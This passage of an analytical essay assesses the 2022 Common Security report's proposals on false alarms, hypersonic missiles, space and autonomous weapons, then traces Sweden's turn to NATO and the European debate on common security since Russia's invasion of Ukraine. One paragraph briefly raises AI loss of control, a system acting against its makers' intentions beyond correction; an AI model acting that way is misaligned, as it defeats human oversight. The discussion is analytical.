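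Shorter missile flight times do not reduce the time officers need to recognise a false alarm. On 9 November 1979 a test scenario entered the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, and its screens showed a mass attack. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officers noticed anomalies within about a minute and established in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, detected none, and the satellites had seen no launches.

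Hypersonic gliders would make such a check harder. A rocket launches the glider, which then flies without power through the upper atmosphere. Because it flies lower than a ballistic warhead, the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar for longer. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a RAND Corporation calculation that, for weapons with a range of 3,000 kilometres, ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact but a glider only about 6 minutes before. If officers waited for radar and then needed six minutes to check the alarm, as in 1979, they would have about six minutes left with a ballistic warhead and none with a glider.

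An empty radar screen would also be less reassuring. In 1979 it was good evidence that no missiles were coming, but in an attack with gliders the screen would be empty at first.

Brown's figure of six minutes may be too favourable, since he was arguing that the incident gave "considerable reassurance". According to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If that is right, a six-minute warning would have run out before officers found the mistake. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious".

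The president's deadline is also partly a matter of choice. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start launching missiles at minute 35 or later, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president could therefore wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate, at the risk of losing the land-based missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts question whether the United States should keep the option of launching promptly, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental war. Giving up this option would be the most direct way to gain time, but it is not among the report's 25 recommendations. The promise of no first use would not help, because a president who believes a false alarm thinks the other side has already fired.

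### Hypersonic missiles and outer space

The drafters object to hypersonic missiles because they can manoeuvre, make their target hard to predict and give radar less time to track them. Speed alone would be a poor reason for a ban, since the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles also travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Manoeuvrability would not be enough to define the ban either, because engineers first developed manoeuvrable warheads for ballistic missiles in the 1960s, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021). Negotiators would need to define which of these weapons the ban covers, and the drafters did not offer a definition.

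Tracy and Wright also found that the threat from gliders was smaller than many people claimed. They modelled a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass on the same type of rocket. Over intercontinental distances, air resistance throughout the glide made the glider slower than a ballistic missile on a low, flattened path. Friction with the air also made the glider so hot that existing American satellites could detect it for most of its flight. They concluded that gliders were unlikely to shorten the victim's time to respond by much.

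These results are compatible with the radar figures, because satellites would detect a glider early and radar would confirm the detection late. For the United States and Russia, which have warning satellites, protecting those satellites may matter more than banning gliders, especially as the ban would still allow ballistic missiles, which are faster. A country that depends on ground radar would lose much more of its warning time.

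The recommendation also does not account for why Russia and China want these weapons. Klare writes that both developed hypersonic warheads for their long-range missiles, evidently to get past American missile defences. If Moscow fears that those defences could stop its retaliation, a ban on gliders alone would make it feel less safe. Negotiating about gliders and missile defences together would be more consistent with common security, but none of the recommendations mentions missile defence.

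RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) had already made a more modest proposal, that the United States, Russia and China agree not to export complete hypersonic missiles or their major components. It argued that the spread of these weapons would give countries an incentive to become "trigger-happy". The three powers could have accepted this without giving up anything they relied on against each other, but it would not have reduced the danger between them.

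The proposal on outer space is the vaguest of the six. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones. A satellite that can disable other satellites looks much the same whether its owner means to attack or defend, so rivals have a reason to build their own. The report acknowledges that weapons in space create a new domain for conflict "whether offensive or defensive", but it asks only for a stronger treaty and a "new culture of responsible space governance", without saying which weapons or activities the treaty should forbid.

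### Autonomous weapons

The 2022 Common Security report is concerned mostly about the people autonomous weapons might kill. It argues that nobody can rely on algorithms to identify legitimate targets, and that killing people by algorithm, without human control, violates basic principles of law and morality.

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use no more force than their military objective needs. Klare gives the example of fighters who mount a rocket launcher on an ordinary pickup truck and cover it with a tarpaulin. An experienced soldier might tell that truck from a civilian one, but Klare doubts that a robot would. In one experiment, image-recognition software repeatedly identified a turtle as a rifle. It is also unclear whom a court should hold responsible if a machine kills the wrong person.

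Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the software will become good enough to respect the law. If they are right, this will answer the objection about mistakes, but not the moral objection that only a human being may decide to take a human life, however accurate the machine. The report uses both arguments, although they lead to different rules. If mistakes were the only problem, governments could permit weapons that pass strict tests, so the report needs the moral argument to justify the complete prohibition it recommends.

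Neither argument depends on fear between rivals, and the ban would matter just as much in a civil war. But autonomous weapons can also make nuclear rivals fear each other. Klare describes swarms of drones that could hunt for missile submarines and mobile launchers, which a state keeps hidden so that it can retaliate after a first strike. A government that thinks drones can find them may put its nuclear weapons on higher alert. An armed drone that has lost contact with its controllers might also attack a command post and start an escalation that nobody ordered. These dangers give governments a selfish reason to accept limits. The report mentions them only briefly, noting that autonomous and digital systems leave less time to identify a false alarm.

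### What the proposals leave out

The 2022 Common Security report treats AI only as a part of weapons and command systems. It does not discuss general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of civilian and military tasks, or the companies that build them. It also does not consider loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Its request that "humans keep control over weapons" refers to commanders handing decisions to machines.

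These omissions were not unusual in arms-control writing in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Klare's collection, published a few months after ChatGPT's release, calls AI an "omni-use" technology but lists only military uses, from maintenance to drone strikes. Klare came closer to the problem of control by quoting a warning from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that even the states that build an AI-operated weapon may not know what it will do in a given situation.

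The lack of definitions is harder to excuse because the US Defense Department had defined autonomous weapons in 2012. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a government would want to know before signing whether the prohibition covers them.

The drafters also neglected verification. None of the six recommendations explains how anyone would check that states comply, although the drafters wrote elsewhere in the report that a new approach to peace should have verification "at its heart". Specialists were already working on the question. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *New Tools for Transparency, Verification, and Confidence Building* (2021) describes a webinar on new technologies and verification that the center held six weeks before the Common Security project's own webinar.

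Some of the proposed bans would be much harder to verify than others. Satellites can observe the test flight of a hypersonic missile, but Klare notes that existing inspection methods cannot detect cyber weapons. A drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step after inspectors had left. A government would have to show a rival some of its most secret systems to prove that it had not automated its nuclear command, and the rival could use what it learned to prepare the kind of cyber attack that the drafters also wanted to ban.

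## The report's reception and Sweden's decision to join NATO

### Who noticed the report

Few people outside the peace and labour movements seem to have noticed the 2022 report. The No to NATO network offered the International Peace Bureau's English and German versions on its website, and TRANSCEND Media Service, a peace site, reposted the text. Sundström presented the recommendations on the website of the Progressive Alliance, an international association of social democratic parties. Independent press coverage appears to have been very thin. An item about the launch on the New Zealand news site Scoop was a press release from the Olof Palme International Center and its partners.

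The scholarly journal *Environmental Policy and Law* published a 14-page article by Sundström (2022). The editor explains in a note that she took it from the report with slight edits and no change of substance, and welcomes it partly because a UN environmental conference was due to open in Stockholm in June 2022. Because the article is a reprint, its publication does not show that any scholar had assessed the report's proposals.

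In November 2022 the German foreign-policy journal *WeltTrends* published a comment by the political scientist Wolfgang Schwarz (2022). *Ost-West-Sicherheit oder Palme 2.0* urged readers to keep the Palme Commission's findings from being forgotten. Schwarz admitted that such ideas came either much too late or much too early, depending on one's point of view, but hoped they would be useful when the West eventually made a new start with Russia. He did not mention the 2022 report, although it was seven months old, available in German, and came from a project that presented itself as a "Palme 2.0".

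The Palme Center made another attempt in May 2023. In *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*, Sundström and Björn Lindh, the original project's coordinator, condensed the report for a volume on international cooperation published by Global Policy Forum Europe. The title echoed the New Agenda for Peace, proposals that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was preparing for member states. The paper also quoted Guterres from an August 2022 Security Council meeting on "promoting common security", but in the quoted passage he spoke of the strain on "collective security", a different doctrine.

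Most of the chapter repeats the wording of 2022, but it leaves out the call for a ceasefire in Ukraine, the demand that Washington and Moscow resume strategic stability talks immediately, and the proposed ban on automated nuclear command. Sundström and Lindh gave no reasons for the omissions. They described their list as a selection and may have cut it for length. They kept the line against new military alliances, a month after Finland had joined NATO and while Sweden was waiting to join.

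The report itself was mostly ignored. In an article printed by the Taipei Times (2024), Sundström said that after the invasion people thought it "totally naive to talk about peace" and called her side "Putinist". But they were attacking a general attitude, and nobody in the article, including Sundström, mentions the report. Swedish politicians rejected several of the report's assumptions in spring 2022, as their decision on NATO shows, but they did not argue against its recommendations.

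### Sweden's turn to NATO

Sweden had stayed out of military alliances since the early nineteenth century. In the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026), the political scientist Douglas Brommesson writes that Social Democrats under Olof Palme also came to see neutrality as a chance to be an active critic and mediator. Sweden kept a strong national defence and cooperated covertly with the United States and other Western countries, in case an attacker did not respect its neutrality.

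By 2022 Sweden had already given up much of its old policy of neutrality. The law professor Per Cramér points out in *Ett svenskt NATO-medlemskap i ett europeiskt sammanhang* that Sweden had never committed itself to neutrality by treaty and had always reserved the right to change course. In 2009 it declared that it would not remain passive if another EU member or a Nordic country was attacked. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Sweden sent weapons to a country at war for the first time since the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. Cramér therefore regards the NATO application as a fairly small but decisive step in a process that began in the early 2000s.

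The governing Social Democrats had given no sign of taking that step. At their congress in November 2021 the defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, guaranteed that he would never take part in an application. Bjereld and Oscarsson (2023), in *Ovisshetens tid*, a volume from the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg, trace how quickly this position collapsed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February 2022 | The foreign minister, Ann Linde, tells parliament that the government does not intend to apply and that non-alignment serves Sweden well |
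| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 8 March | The prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, says an application would further destabilise Europe |
| 9 March | Hultqvist agrees with her, but adds that one should "never say never" |
| 2 April | Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, says her country must decide soon whether to apply |
| 13 May | A working group of all the parliamentary parties publishes its security review |
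| 15 May | The Social Democratic party board says yes to an application |
| 16 May | The government decides to apply |
| 17–18 May | Sweden and Finland sign and submit their applications |

*Common Security 2022* came out in the middle of this reversal, 24 days before the party board met.

Andersson's remark of 8 March was a common-security argument, although she did not call it one. She judged a Swedish precaution by how it would affect the wider confrontation, including how Moscow might react. Two months later, according to the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI, 2024), she had examined the other options and saw no alternative to NATO membership.

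Finland was a large part of the reason Sweden applied to join NATO. The two countries' armed forces had planned closely together, and if Finland joined, Sweden would be the only Nordic country outside the alliance. At home, the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party, changed their position in spring 2022, which created a parliamentary majority for an application. Bjereld and Oscarsson think the Social Democrats would have had trouble defending continued opposition to membership during the autumn election campaign.

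The Government of Sweden's security review, *Deterioration of the security environment* (2022), gave the official reasoning for the decision. It describes Russia as a revisionist state that denies Ukraine's right to exist and uses force to create spheres of influence, and it calls the crisis "structural, systematic and enduring". If this description is right, Sweden could do little to calm Russia by staying outside NATO. The review acknowledges that Russia's intentions are uncertain, but treats the uncertainty as something Swedish policy must guard against.

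The working group's most practical argument was that none of Sweden's roughly twenty defence partnerships obliged anyone to come to its aid. Ukraine had been a NATO partner too, and the invasion made clear that the alliance's promise of mutual defence covered only members. The working group considered bilateral alliances unrealistic and found no political will for collective defence within the EU. It did not formally recommend applying to join NATO, but its conclusions left few other options.

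The group also considered how Russia, which had threatened "military measures" if Sweden joined, would react. AFP's *Swedish security review paves way for NATO bid* (2022) reported that Linde, presenting the findings, acknowledged that Russia would view membership negatively but did not expect a conventional attack in response. The group expected membership to raise the threshold for conflict in northern Europe. The government had treated Russian alarm as a reason not to apply in March, but by May it saw this as a risk to manage in the months before NATO's defence guarantee covered Sweden.

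The Left Party and the Greens dissented only in part. Both endorsed the first four chapters, which cover Russia's conduct, the Western response and existing Swedish policy, but disagreed with the chapters on the limits of Sweden's partnerships and on NATO membership.

Linde signed the application on 17 May. In June she gave parliament a new foreign policy declaration, less than four months after the last one. The Government of Sweden's *Statement of Foreign Policy 2022* (2022) opens by describing a "dark new chapter" in European history and predicts that the Russian threat will last a long time.

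### Public opinion

Each autumn the SOM Institute asks Swedes what they think of the proposal to join NATO. Between 2021 and 2022 it measured the largest and fastest change ever recorded in Swedish opinion on a single political issue.

| View of Swedish NATO membership | Autumn 2021 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal | 29% | 64% |
| Neither good nor bad | 42% | 22% |
| Bad proposal | 29% | 14% |
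| Good proposal, Social Democratic sympathisers only | 19% | 63% |

In Kantar Public's weekly polls, support for joining NATO rose to 49 per cent in early March. It slipped for about two weeks, at roughly the time Andersson warned against an application, and recovered after Finland signalled its interest in April. By 30 April, 51 per cent of both voters overall and Social Democratic sympathisers were in favour, so the party's supporters had come to back membership before its board did. The dip in March may mean that Andersson could still influence them, but only about 300 Social Democrats answered each poll, so small changes are weak evidence.

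In the same volume, Ydén, Bjereld and Berndtsson write that the Russian leadership was the great campaigner for Swedish membership. They also report record opposition to cutting defence spending. No party's sympathisers favoured cuts on balance, and even those of the Left Party were evenly divided. The 2022 report's proposal to reduce military spending by 2 per cent a year had almost no natural base of support in Sweden, where the sponsors launched the report.

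### The argument in Palme's party

In the Riksdag's debate on 16 May, recorded in *Särskild debatt med anledning av rapporten från de säkerhetspolitiska överläggningarna* (2022), supporters of membership argued that Russia might take risks close to Sweden similar to those it had taken in Ukraine, and that Sweden therefore needed the formal security guarantee that only membership would bring. Social Democrats who had valued non-alignment could accept this without deciding that the policy had always been wrong, as long as they believed that it no longer worked, especially with Finland inside the alliance.

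Opponents in the party worried more that Sweden would lose its independent voice. Lisa Nåbo, who chaired the Social Democratic youth association, told the Taipei Times that non-alignment had allowed Sweden "to criticize and prioritize humanity and solidarity". The Greens (Miljöpartiet) also objected to nuclear weapons, arguing in their motion to reject membership, *med anledning av prop. 2022/23:74 Sveriges medlemskap i Nato* (2023), that an alliance relying on nuclear deterrence was the wrong answer to the new situation.

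The economist Lars Calmfors (2022) had separated these two kinds of argument at the end of April in *Den ensidiga debatten äventyrar legitimiteten för ett svenskt Nato-medlemskap*. One concerns Sweden's own safety and the other the role Swedes want their country to play in the world. A voter can agree with Andersson about the first and with Nåbo about the second, and then has to decide how much influence as a mediator is worth and whether Russia would still listen to a Swedish mediator. The party had little time to discuss this. Its leaders held a dialogue in which they told members how they saw the threat, but the board did not take up calls for an extra congress. Bjereld and Oscarsson note that the internal critics had no prominent figures in positions of power.

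Several participants thought that the wider debate was unfair to critics. Nåbo complained that anyone who criticised NATO was treated as "automatically pro-Russian". Before the prime minister changed her mind, the opposition leader, Ulf Kristersson, said that her comments against joining pleased only Russia. Calmfors also found the debate conformist. His view is stronger evidence because he favoured membership, and people on the losing side often feel that they did not get a hearing.

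The problem also predates the war. Linus Hagström, a political scientist at the Swedish Defence University, had studied the debate in the press and on Twitter and interviewed people on both sides. In April 2021, ten months before the invasion, he published an essay whose title translates as "When everyone becomes a traitor". He later wrote that Sweden's rapid change of course did not surprise him at all.

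The Palme Center does not appear to have issued a formal statement for or against membership. Publicly opposing membership would have set it against the leadership of a party that had helped to found it. Sundström's later comments criticize the mood more than the alliance. In 2024 she called Prime Minister Kristersson's warnings of war "reckless" and said that Sweden was not "on the brink of war". Two years earlier, in the foreword to *Common Security 2022*, she had described the world as "on the brink of a new world war". Her remarks differed in scope, one being about Sweden and the other about the world, but both sides evidently found such language useful when it supported their case.

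Joining NATO did not by itself require Sweden to give up common security. Several of Palme's commissioners came from NATO countries, and a member state can still press for arms control and for attention to an adversary's fears. Sweden did give up non-alignment, the position from which Palme had tried to bring the two sides together. The decision is harder to reconcile with the 2022 report, which called for governments to reassess existing alliances and replace them with cooperation.

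### Weapons or a ceasefire

The 2022 report had left open whether to arm Ukraine, and people who shared much of its outlook went on to disagree about this.

An American peace campaigner called the invasion criminal and held Vladimir Putin principally responsible for it in a speech at a conference in Hamburg in April 2023, published by Common Dreams. But the speaker argued that NATO's expansion had been the first breach of the promise that no state would increase its security at another's expense, and that the most urgent task was to press governments for a ceasefire before the war escalated. Ahead of a peace summit in Vienna that June, a coalition and 92 American organisations were collecting signatures for a statement to the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents that neither Russia nor Ukraine could achieve total military victory.

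Unlike the 2022 report, the speech also proposed terms for negotiations, which could begin with guarantees of Ukraine's sovereignty and neutrality, along with major Russian withdrawals. But Sweden had just examined a similar position for itself and found it unsafe, with Ukraine as the main example of what happens to a country outside the alliance. Guarantees might make neutrality safer for Ukraine than non-alignment had seemed to Sweden, but that would depend on who gave them and whether the guarantors would fight, which the speech does not specify.

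Swedish opponents of NATO did not usually oppose military aid to Ukraine. In their motion rejecting membership, the Greens also supported the military aid that Sweden and the EU were giving Ukraine. The Left Party backed military aid too, according to Hyde-Price (2025) in *The Future of NATO*, a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats. An article for the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Left party, advised NATO's Swedish critics to keep supporting Ukraine "unabated" until it could achieve peace on terms it accepted.

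Many of their voters agreed. In the autumn of 2022 the SOM Institute asked whether Sweden was giving Ukraine enough military support. Among sympathisers of the Green Party, to which much of the peace movement has traditionally belonged, 39 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no, the highest share of no answers in any party. Only 15 per cent of Social Democratic sympathisers said no. The Green sample had just 78 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

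Both the campaigners for an immediate ceasefire and the Swedish left wanted the war to end in a settlement. The campaigners thought that further fighting would mainly cause more deaths and raise the risk of nuclear war, while the Swedish left thought that Ukraine needed weapons to obtain a peace worth having. The principle of common security cannot settle this disagreement, because it presupposes that each adversary accepts the other's right to exist.

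The sponsors' later work also diverged. The Hamburg speaker announced a new common security project by the International Peace Bureau, an American campaign group and Peace MOMO in South Korea, covering both Europe and East Asia, but did not name the Palme Center or the International Trade Union Confederation as partners. This may reflect a division of labour more than a quarrel. The speaker praised the 2022 report but remembered it as the product of "a more hopeful time" shortly before the invasion, although it was published afterwards.

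### Sweden inside the alliance

The Swedish parliament approved membership in March 2023. Jonas Sjöstedt, a former leader of the Left Party, writes in *Sweden in NATO* that only his party and the Greens voted against. Turkey and then Hungary delayed the accession, and Sweden joined on 7 March 2024.

The peace movement had lost the argument over joining NATO, but the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society grew from 6,500 members before the invasion to more than 15,000 in 2024. The society condemned NATO membership as a "risky misprioritization" and complained that Sweden had already become weaker on disarmament in several UN processes and had resumed arms exports to Turkey under pressure. The government also cut off money that peace organisations had received since the 1920s. In *Democratic backsliding in Sweden amid militarisation*, Felicia Linsér connects the cut with the movement's marginal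 place in public debate and its weaker ties to political leaders.

Some opponents then turned to shaping Sweden's membership. The Greens accepted the result and did not campaign to leave. Emma Berginger, a Green member of the parliamentary defence committee, wanted to influence Sweden's role in NATO. Ulf Bjereld, a political scientist and active Social Democrat, suggested that the movement should work for a ban on nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. Sweden had joined without preconditions, so such a ban would require a later political decision.

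By 2025 the dispute had moved from membership to its terms. Hyde-Price found that the parties, except the Left and the Greens, broadly agreed on NATO, but that disagreement continued over nuclear deterrence, how to finance higher defence spending, and the defence cooperation agreement with the United States, which gives American forces access to 17 Swedish bases. In *The NATO Sweden joined no longer exists*, Hagström (2025) asked the government to investigate whether Sweden could terminate the agreement. His reasons were that international politics was changing radically and that Sweden's security analysis was out of date, and had little to do with Russia's fears.

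Doubts about the United States have since affected official policy as well. In November 2026 the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, described Sweden as moving back towards several layers of security cooperation, amid signs of a weaker transatlantic link. Sweden used such a network before 2022 to avoid joining NATO, and now adds other partnerships to its membership. Brommesson still sees tension between Sweden's older identity as an independent internationalist and its new place at the centre of Western institutions.

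A month earlier, in *Natos framtidsplaner leder fel*, Lars Ingelstam (2026) had criticised NATO from a position closer to Palme's. He wrote that the alliance was also supposed to work for détente and a peaceful world order, but that hurried, short-term decisions in recent years had tied its members to military solutions. He took Swedish membership as given and asked NATO to do more of what the Palme Commission had wanted from both alliances in 1982.

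## Did the invasion refute common security? The European argument since 2022

Joining NATO settled what Sweden would do, but not whether common security had been a mistake. Europeans have argued about that since February 2022, often at cross purposes, because people use the phrase for three different claims:

1. States that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons have to avoid war together.
2. Arms control and confidence-building measures make war less likely.
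3. Europe can have a single security order that includes Russia.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A government can negotiate with Moscow about nuclear missiles and still think Russia has no place in a European security order while its troops are in Ukraine.

### The three claims after February 2022

The claim about nuclear war has held up best. NATO governments armed Ukraine but did not send troops to fight for it, and Russia did not openly attack the countries that supplied the weapons. Chatham House, a British think tank that firmly opposes accommodating Russia, writes that Russia's general staff does not believe in mutual security "beyond strategic nuclear weapons", which implies that even the general staff accepts it for those weapons. But the claim offers little to a country without nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can take care not to fight each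 other while one of them invades a neighbour, and that caution may even help the invader, because outsiders hesitate to step in.

Arms control and confidence-building measures have a more mixed record. Fredrik Löjdquist, who directs the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies, argues in Eurozine's *From Helsinki to full-scale invasion* (2025) that the OSCE relied on such measures because its members assumed that wars start through misunderstanding. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the OSCE appointed a panel of eminent persons to restart dialogue, and in 2016 it opened a "structured dialogue" to revive conventional arms control. Löjdquist judges both unsuccessful. Announcing a military exercise in advance may reassure a neighbour that fears an attack, but this does not help if the neighbour is itself planning to attack.

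This is a good reason not to rely on these measures alone. They may still be useful between NATO and Russia, because neither side appears to want a direct war, which makes a false alarm a more likely cause of one. Transparency can also help against a state with bad intentions. Tom Sauer's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* (2026) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that states have more time to react if they can quickly find out who is breaking the rules.

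The invasion did the most damage to the hope for a single order that includes Russia. According to Graham (2024), in *From the Ukraine Conflict to a Secure Europe*, a paper for the US Council on Foreign Relations, it "put an end to European security as a cooperative project". The Swedish defence analyst Robert Dalsjö (2023), in *Kriget i Ukraina och den euroatlantiska säkerhetsordningen*, thinks the project had failed long before. He calls the order of 1990 a fair-weather construction that depended partly on a democratic, rule-abiding Russia. Its members decided by consensus because they expected everyone to cooperate, so their institutions could not act once a large member refused to. By his account, Russia began to fight the order in 2007 or 2008, and little more than a shell remained when the invasion began.

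If Dalsjö is right, the invasion was evidence that common security had failed long before. The invasion is strong evidence that Europe cannot share a security order with the present Russian government, but weaker evidence about whether it could share one with a later government.

### A rival that wants more than safety

Critics most often object that common security cannot restrain a revisionist state. Löjdquist contrasts the Soviet Union, which went to the Helsinki talks in the 1970s to win recognition for the borders and the dominance in eastern Europe it already had, with Putin's Russia, which changes borders by force.

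Some supporters of an inclusive order accept most of this. In *Overcoming the Rivalry Between Military Blocs in Europe*, a paper for a conference of left-wing parties in November 2024, the Russian social scientists Yudin and Budraitskis call the invasion a war of choice. They write that Russia was in no immediate danger in 2014 or 2022, and that Putin openly justified the war with imperial claims, for instance that Odesa is a Russian city. They consider talks with him about a new security order virtually impossible.

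They want Europeans to prepare such an order anyway, so that an attractive offer is waiting when Russia eventually has a new leader. They also think the offer could help bring about that change of leader. In their view, Russia's elites stand by Putin partly because they expect that ending the war would leave the country exposed to a hostile alliance. The elites would have more reason to remove him if they saw a safe future for Russia. This is plausible, but the paper gives no direct evidence that members of the elite reason this way. An early offer could also encourage Putin to wait for a better one.

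Sauer puts more weight on NATO's conduct. He argues that an alliance needs an external enemy and that NATO should have dissolved in 1991 along with the Warsaw Pact. He says NATO's 2008 decision to include Ukraine and Georgia in the Western sphere and the EU's approach to Ukraine in 2013 arguably led to Russia's attacks on both countries. He adds that he wants to describe the aggression, not legitimise it.

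The timing of NATO enlargement fits Russia's war in Georgia better than its war in Ukraine. Löjdquist points out that by 2014 no country bordering Russia had joined NATO for ten years, and that Ukrainian membership was not an issue in 2013 and 2014. Axel Gehring, a member of Germany's Left party, doubts that enlargement threatened Russia's nuclear deterrent, because most of the weapons Russia could retaliate with are on submarines and mobile launchers. He makes this argument in a personal contribution, *Is an Inclusive European Security Architecture Possible?*

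Gehring thinks economic rivalry deserves more attention. Moscow wanted Ukraine in its Eurasian Union, a trade bloc that would help modernise Russian industry, and Ukraine's association agreement with the EU ended that plan. He blames the EU for paying too little attention to this conflict of interests. But if he is right, Russia went to war over an ambition rather than a threat to its survival. More careful trade diplomacy might then have helped, but reassurance about weapons would not have addressed the cause of the war.

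Chatham House also objects that the Russian military does not share the idea. NATO sees cooperation as a way to narrow differences and build trust, whereas Russian planners look for positions of advantage in a future conflict, preferably outside Russia's borders. Marshal Ogarkov thought much the same, yet the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections a few years later, so military doctrine is not an absolute obstacle. But Soviet policy changed because Gorbachev wanted it to, and Putin has shown no such wish. Chatham House itself thinks the end of Putin's rule could create new openings, and wants the West to have the tools of cooperation ready.

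### Did Europe already try accommodation?

In *The war in Ukraine and Europe's external policy*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Arkady Moshes (2022) argues that the West had already tried accommodating Russia and that this had failed. After Russia's war against Georgia in 2008, the United States offered Moscow a "reset" and the EU offered it a partnership for modernisation. When Russia annexed Crimea, the West responded mainly with words. Russia had first cut off gas to Ukraine in 2006, but European governments became more dependent on Russian gas over the next 16 years. Moshes believes this persuaded the Kremlin that it could either intimidate or buy the West.

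He writes that a firmer policy might have averted the full-scale war but most likely would not have prevented a conflict between Russia and the West.

Much of what Moshes describes was commerce. A gas pipeline does not limit the number of tanks near a border or show a neighbour what they are for, so its failure to keep the peace is weak evidence against arms control. Defenders of common security go further and say that Europe never built an inclusive order after 1990. Yudin and Budraitskis cite the NATO-Russia Council, where NATO's members faced Russia as a single bloc, which tempted Moscow to build its own. The council also had no effective way to enforce agreements on either side. Sauer likewise complains that NATO always overshadowed the OSCE, which did include Russia.

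Dalsjö describes the same years very differently. The order of 1990 included Russia, treated large and small states as formally equal and limited conventional forces by treaty. NATO put collective defence aside for about two decades and, according to Löjdquist, began drawing up concrete plans for defending the Baltic states only after 2014. Such considerable restraint is hard to reconcile with the claim that Russia faced a hostile alliance.

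Russia had a say in the OSCE and a forum for talks with NATO, but it had no vote in NATO, the alliance on which most of Europe relied. Sauer sees this as exclusion, while Dalsjö disagrees and credits NATO's enlargement with much of the stability that eastern Europe enjoyed afterwards. They disagree mainly about whether Russia was entitled to influence how its neighbours defended themselves, and less about the institutions.

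### Indivisible security and the veto

Russia has based its claim to such a say on indivisible security, the principle that no state should strengthen its security at another's expense. European governments, including Moscow's, endorsed the principle in the Charter of Paris in 1990. The charter also affirms that every state may choose its own security arrangements. The two commitments can conflict if Ukraine wants to join an alliance that Russia fears.

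Löjdquist's Eurozine essay describes how Russia has used this conflict. After Putin rejected the existing order in a 2007 speech in Munich, Moscow proposed a European security treaty that, in Löjdquist's reading, would have given it an effective veto over other countries' entry into NATO and the EU. Later, when other OSCE members raised Russia's violations, its diplomats invoked indivisible security. They suggested that each side was right about some principles and that everyone now had to find a balance. Several European capitals and OSCE chairs were receptive to this argument.

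In December 2021, with its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia presented draft treaties to the United States and NATO. It demanded legal guarantees that NATO would not expand further, as well as limits on allied forces in the alliance's eastern member states. Löjdquist argues that the drafts would have restricted those countries' sovereignty and left northern and central Europe indefensible.

The principle leaves open who decides when one state's security comes at another's expense. If every state may decide for itself, Russia can forbid Ukraine to join an alliance, but Ukraine can also forbid Russia to station an army on Ukraine's border. Russia claimed this right but denied it to Ukraine. Chatham House attributes this to imperial powers' traditional view that their own security matters more than their neighbours'.

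Under the Palme Commission's definition of common security, every nation has a right to security, so Ukraine's claim is as good as Russia's. A government that accepts this should consider how its plans look to a rival, and may change them as a result, but the rival has no veto. The 2022 report somewhat blurred the distinction between considering a rival's fears and giving it a veto, because it called for a reassessment of alliances without saying whose fears should count.

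Yudin and Budraitskis try to rule out a veto by adding that no country may gain security at the expense of another's sovereignty. Their plan for an all-European organisation would leave each state free to join other alliances, but all members would have to approve military operations and increases in certain kinds of weapons. If Russia were a member, Poland would need its consent to acquire more of these weapons, and Ukraine might need it to organise its own defence. The OSCE, which also decides by consensus, shows the danger of this rule. In 2014 it spoke of a conflict "in and around Ukraine" because its members could not agree to name Russia as the aggressor.

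### What deterrence did and did not do

Defenders of common security also point out that deterrence did not prevent the war, but Ukraine had no ally committed to fight for it. NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member, without setting a date or protecting it in the meantime. Löjdquist (2026), in *The unfulfilled European Zeitenwende on Russia*, blames this grey zone between the alliance and Russia for making the invasion possible. Ukraine's own forces did not deter Russia either, although they proved much harder to defeat than Moscow had expected.

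Countries with an alliance guarantee have fared better. Russia has not openly attacked a NATO member, even though by Sauer's count in early 2026 Western countries had spent $300 billion on economic and military support for Ukraine. Yudin and Budraitskis want to overcome the division into blocs, but they reject calls to disband NATO now because they accept that membership has become a crucial guarantee for countries near Russia.

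The absence of an attack is still imperfect evidence, because Russia may not have planned one. Löjdquist himself expects Moscow to seek political submission, partly through hybrid warfare (hostile acts short of open war), and does not think it wants to occupy the whole of any NATO country. Russia also did not attack the Baltic states in the years when NATO had no concrete plans for their defence. The promise of help may have been enough to deter it, or it may have had other priorities.

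Nuclear deterrence also restrained the West. Löjdquist writes that Russia has exploited the fear of escalation to limit what Western governments are willing to do for Ukraine. A supporter of common security would call some of that caution prudent. This is difficult to settle from the record, because a government that withheld a weapon cannot know how Russia would have responded to its delivery.

Deterrence also cannot provide the rules a ceasefire would need. Sauer lists a clear line between the armies, buffer zones, limits on heavy weapons, a joint military commission and neutral monitors along a land border of about 2,000 kilometres. These are arms control and confidence-building measures, whatever one thinks of a wider order with Russia. Löjdquist warns that Moscow treats negotiations as a continuation of the war by other means. If so, Ukraine would need both the rules and enough military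 strength to deter Russia from breaking them.

### The German Social Democrats

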